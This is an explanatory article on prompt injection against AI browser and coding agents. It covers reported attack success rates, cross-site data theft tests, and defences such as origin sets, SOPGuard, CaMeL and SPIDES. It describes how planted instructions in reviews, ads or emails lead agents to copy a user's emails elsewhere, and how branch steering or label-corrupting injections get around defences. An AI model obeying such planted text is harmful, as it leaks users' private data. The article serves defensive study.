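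The comparison between companies on the fixed set is also uneven. Anthropic ran Claude without its extra safeguards but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks, so its score is not directly comparable with the rest. With those reservations, attacks given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0% against Opus 5.

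Settings that seem minor can also affect how vulnerable an agent is. Extended reasoning made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser (31.5% with it, 17.8% without) but less vulnerable in coding (7.03% with it, 17.44% without). Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 as users encounter it, with a blocking classifier that can hand a request to the older Opus 4.8, so the resulting rate covers both models and the classifier.

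Some developers publish a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. Cross reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection. Subtracting this from 100 gives 2.87%, which can be ranked against Anthropic's figures only if the attacks, the number of attempts and the scoring match.

### Nearly solved, or untested against what comes next

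The July results give some support to the optimistic title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 resisted most attacks by itself, and auto mode stopped the rest. Anthropic also thinks its tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly which agent and safeguards will read a page, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Microsoft also combines several defences, including spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

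Even with these defences, user instructions and page text still reach the model through the same channel, which sceptics see as the cause of the problem. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that no AI agent was secure against such attacks. That December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder recalls. Both statements predate the 2026 results, so neither is evidence against those results.

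High scores on these tests also call for caution. Anthropic retired a previous benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. On the replacement, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, so the earlier scores had reflected both the models' resistance and a lack of difficult attacks in the old test.

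An outside result from August 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported that attacks on Anthropic's coding agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample, although a vendor hired by Anthropic had measured 0% over 72 scenarios. A coding agent has different tools from a browser agent, so this does not overturn the browser result, but it shows that a broad test can find no successful attacks even when an attack aimed at a particular weakness would often succeed. Wu and colleagues deceived much older agents, but their study covers persuasion and false pretexts, which a test of planted commands may barely measure.

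Even a low attack success rate can matter when many agents read the same page. Suppose the true rate with auto mode is 0.1%. A test with 1,290 independent attempts would still record no successes more than a quarter of the time. If 100,000 agents visited a page with such an attack, it would redirect about 100 of them. That would make the attack worthwhile for the attacker even though the risk to each ticket buyer is small.

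The optimistic reading is therefore reasonable for attacks like those in the tests, but not for attacks that nobody has tried yet. The evidence for it is much stronger than it was in 2025. For the ticket buyer, the July results are a good reason to use auto mode when the agent browses fares, but not to drop the confirmation before it pays.

Attacks by outsiders on the finished product would be more informative than another set of prepared scenarios. Anthropic has published results of such attacks on earlier models from a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find. It was still setting up a bounty for Opus 5 when it released the system card.

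## Limiting which sites and data the agent can connect

Suppose the cheapest fare is $620, and the airline has emailed the user a code for $40 off. An agent signed in to both the user's mailbox and the airline's site can find the code, enter it at checkout and buy the ticket for $580. But if a traveller's review on the airline's page contains planted instructions for AI agents to copy the user's recent emails into a new review, an agent that obeys will publish those emails.

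Training and scanning make the agent less likely to obey malicious instructions. Developers can also restrict which sites the agent can connect to and where it can send data, so that it causes less harm if it does obey them.

### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

The browser's same-origin policy stops one origin's scripts from reading another's pages. Users can still move data between sites themselves, for example by copying a code from an email into a checkout form.

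A web agent reads and types much as a person does. When it copies emails into an airline's review form, the same-origin policy allows it, because the airline's page only receives text in a form field and none of its scripts have read the mailbox. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a new automated channel between sites, because what it reads on one site stays in its history and it can write that data on another.

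### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI agents in late January and early February 2026. They embedded a page from one origin in a page from another, as a news site embeds an advertisement, and examined what each agent could read and do:

| Browser and agent | Reads an embedded page from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
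|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

An attacker needs both abilities to steal data this way, so the first four agents met the conditions for the attack. The researchers carried out the theft only on Atlas. In one version, the outer page took data from an embedded page, and in the other, the embedded page took data from the outer page. The second version is more worrying because sites with private data usually block other sites from embedding them, but many of them embed third-party advertisements.

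Roesner and Kohlbrenner planted only simple instructions, which the other three agents refused to follow, so the study does not establish that an attacker could have robbed users of all four. It does show that the separation between sites depended on the model's resistance to injection. Claude's resistance has improved a great deal since then, and OpenAI has retired Atlas, so the results do not describe current products.

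An agent's memory can also combine data from different sites. Comet answered a question about a fictional user by combining facts from pages it had read on different sites in earlier conversations. An agent could later present a false phone number from a phishing page as a bank's real number, even if the page contained no planted instructions.

The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report and responded thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied when the paper came out, and Perplexity later declined the report too, according to the University of Washington. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits did not name the products it had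 exploited because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. The firm mainly advised developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's approach in Chrome is to limit which sites the agent can use for each task. Parker describes two sets of origins:

- **Read-only:** the agent may read these sites.
- **Read-writable:** the agent may also click and type on these sites.

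To buy the ticket, the agent could have read-only access to the mailbox and read-write access to the airline's site. It could find the discount code but could not forward an email. If the airline's page contained a hotel advertisement from an origin in neither the read-only nor the read-writable set, Chrome would not show it to the model, so any instructions planted there would have no effect.

A separate component, the gating function, decides which sites are relevant to the task. It does not receive page content, so planted text cannot directly influence it to add a site. Before the agent opens a new site, or a page redirects it to one, a version of the User Alignment Critic has to approve it.

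Chrome also checks web addresses that the model writes, because an agent can leak data just by opening an address with private text added to the end. Ordinary code restricts these addresses to known public ones.

The first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. This is consistent with the Washington finding that Gemini read embedded pages from other origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

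Even the full design would not prevent the leak in the ticket example. The agent needs to read the mailbox and write on the airline's site, so the sets would include both sites and allow it to copy private emails into a review. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about permissions in general. If an agent may send email, an attacker can get it to put private data in a plausible message. To prevent this, the browser has to track the data as well as the sites.

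### SOPGuard

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, does track the data. For the discount code, it would work as follows:

1. The agent reads the email, and SOPGuard stores the text with the mailbox's origin as its label.
2. The agent extracts the code. SOPGuard records that the code came from the email and gives it the same label.
3. The agent tries to type the code into the airline's page. SOPGuard compares the code's label with the page's origin and finds that they differ.
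4. SOPGuard holds the action and shows the user a warning that names both origins. The agent types the code only if the user approves.

Text that draws on several sources receives all their labels, but it is hard to identify which sources the agent used. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify the earlier texts it drew on. If SOPGuard instead labelled each new text with every site the agent had visited, opening the mailbox once would trigger a warning on every later form. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the labels closely matched those of human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

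SOPGuard therefore relies on a model that may itself be under attack. Wang and colleagues tried injections designed to corrupt the labels as well as steal the data, and these raised the leak rate only slightly. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might cause more leaks.

SOPBench measures leaks by combining ten kinds of page containing private data with five kinds of destination. In the main test, the agent completes a task on a private page, such as a mailbox, then visits a destination where an attacker has planted a request for the data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

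Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data from email to a Reddit page in 28% of runs when the researchers wrote the injection by hand, and in 68% when a program refined the injection by trial and error. Both kinds worked every time when the destination was an online form the attacker fully controlled.

SOPBench also includes cases without an attacker, in which the user asks the agent to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on it. The page embeds another site's page, and the agent copied the embedded page's contents every time. Whether this should count as a violation is debatable, since the user asked for a summary of the whole page. When the agent visited two separate pages in turn without an injection, the researchers saw no leaks.

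SOPGuard reduced violations to zero, with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the number the agent completed did not change significantly.

A transfer that the user approves does not count as a violation, so the count of zero violations excludes transfers that the user approved by mistake. In the ticket example, the warnings for the discount code and the stolen emails would name the same two sites, so a user who had just approved the first might well approve the second. A warning that also showed the text being transferred would make the difference obvious.

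### Information-flow control

SOPGuard is a simple form of information-flow control, a long-established security technique in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. Fuller versions use both an integrity label, which records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only those allowed to read both may read the result:

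R = R₁ ∩ R₂

*Flowsh* (2026) gives the example of one file that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read text derived from both. In the ticket example, the user and the airline may read the discount code, but only the user may read a private email. The agent could enter the code at checkout but could not send the airline text combining the code with the email. The combined text also counts as untrusted if either piece was untrusted.

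### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind combined such labels with a strict division of work in a design called CaMeL. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model plans the task from the user's request and never sees untrusted content. It writes the plan as a short program. For the ticket, the plan might be:

```
email = read_latest_email(sender = "airline")
code  = ask_reader("What is the discount code?", email)
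page  = open_checkout(flight, code)
total = ask_reader("What is the total?", page)
if total <= 600: buy(flight, code)
```

Another model, the reader in this example, extracts values from emails and pages but cannot call tools. An ordinary program runs the plan, labels each value with its source and who is allowed to see it, and checks the labels before every tool call.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the reader receives it, and the reader cannot forward anything. The plan also contains no forwarding step. The reader could still return a false value, such as an attacker's address in a task that involves sending a document. The program can then block the message because the labels show that the address came from an untrusted source. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL prevented nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark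 for agents that use tools, while completing a similar share of tasks.

This works less well when an agent controls a screen, because a planner that never sees the screen cannot know what will appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner prepare for many possibilities. Its plans for desktop tasks contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. With this design, frontier models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

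An attacker could still influence which branch the program took, which the researchers call branch steering. For example, most plans included a step for closing cookie banners, so the researchers put a fake banner inside an advertisement to lead the agent to another site. CaMeL's data rules are hard to apply here because the same click command might close a banner or buy a ticket.

### Labels within a page

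An origin is often too broad a label. The airline's checkout page might contain the airline's own price, reviews by strangers and the user's saved card, all from one origin. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, have the site's owner label these parts in the HTML. The agent then sees placeholders for anything untrusted or private:

```
Total $620
Latest review: [var_2]
Saved card: [var_3]
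```

The agent can pass a placeholder to a form or a tool-less model without seeing the placeholder's contents. It can also read the contents, but after it reads untrusted text such as a stranger's review, the user must approve every later click on any site where they may have an account. The agent may send private data only to the origins listed on the data's label, unless the user approves or nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. SPIDES blocks scripts entirely because it cannot predict what they will do.

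Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES and SOPGuard on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard did badly partly because it checks only transfers between sites, and many attacks stayed within one site. The test assumed that planted instructions always take control of a model that reads them, so these figures are not estimates of how often real attacks would work.

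SPIDES reduced how many tasks most models completed. The agent completed 86% of ordinary tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 91% without a defence, and 77% with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 88%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES, partly because hiding passwords from the main model prevented some refusals. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. It also roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

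The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels and a user who always recognises a harmful request. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which they say most sites could manage. But many sites neglect accessibility information, and a site that gains from misleading agents has a reason to mislabel its content.

### Useful tasks cross sites

The main objection to all these limits is that people want agents because they can work across sites. Lee, Keum and colleagues note in *Site Isolation is Dead* that agents often have to cross the boundaries browsers use to isolate sites. Of Zverev and colleagues' 56 ordinary tasks, 22 required moving data between origins. A browser that enforced the same-origin policy on agents without exceptions would prevent the ticket buyer from using the discount code.

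Restricting data within a single site can also be too strict. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that replies to meeting requests with the user's free times. This assistant would fail the classical security standard because a stranger's email causes it to reveal private data, even though the user asked it to share those times.

Dongol proposes comparing the assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys planted instructions. The real assistant is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also learn from the imaginary one. It may send the user's free times, since a genuine request would have revealed them anyway, but it may not add a password reset code, because the imaginary assistant would never send one.

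Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if its first read of untrusted content permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call. However, losing these tools can make a task impossible. For example, the ticket agent could not buy the ticket if it could no longer type or click after reading an email.

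Approvals let the agent keep its tools, but they need to be specific. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the system treats this as permission to send any one message. An injected instruction then gets the agent to use that permission to send private data first. The attack fails if the approval covers only the exact text of the reply. For the ticket, the user should therefore approve entering this particular code at checkout, rather than anything the agent might write to the airline's site.

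Labels can also build up until they block ordinary work, which is called label creep. An agent that reads the whole mailbox may have a history so restricted that every later form needs approval. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents, without using a language model. Dividing the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced label creep, but no arrangement eliminated it. The researchers conclude that such systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

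The ticket buyer could have one agent read the mailbox and pass only the discount code to a second agent, then approve sending the code to the airline. This answers much of the objection, because the task doesn't require moving the rest of the mailbox. But it still takes extra work, either from the user who approves the transfer or from the site owner who labels the data.

### What these limits cannot stop

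Some leaks stay within one site. If an agent forwards a private email to a stranger through the user's own mailbox, the data never leaves the mailbox's origin, so SOPGuard raises no warning. SPIDES would require approval if untrusted text had influenced the agent, but its confidentiality labels list sites rather than people, so it cannot always distinguish a colleague from a stranger who uses the same email service.

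These limits also do little to prevent a wrong purchase on a permitted site. If the fare rises to $700, or the airline has already ticked a box for insurance, the limits don't block the purchase because the agent sends the user's details only to the airline. SPIDES would treat the airline's price as trusted, even if it left out the card fee. To enforce the $600 limit, the harness has to check the full total just before the agent pays.
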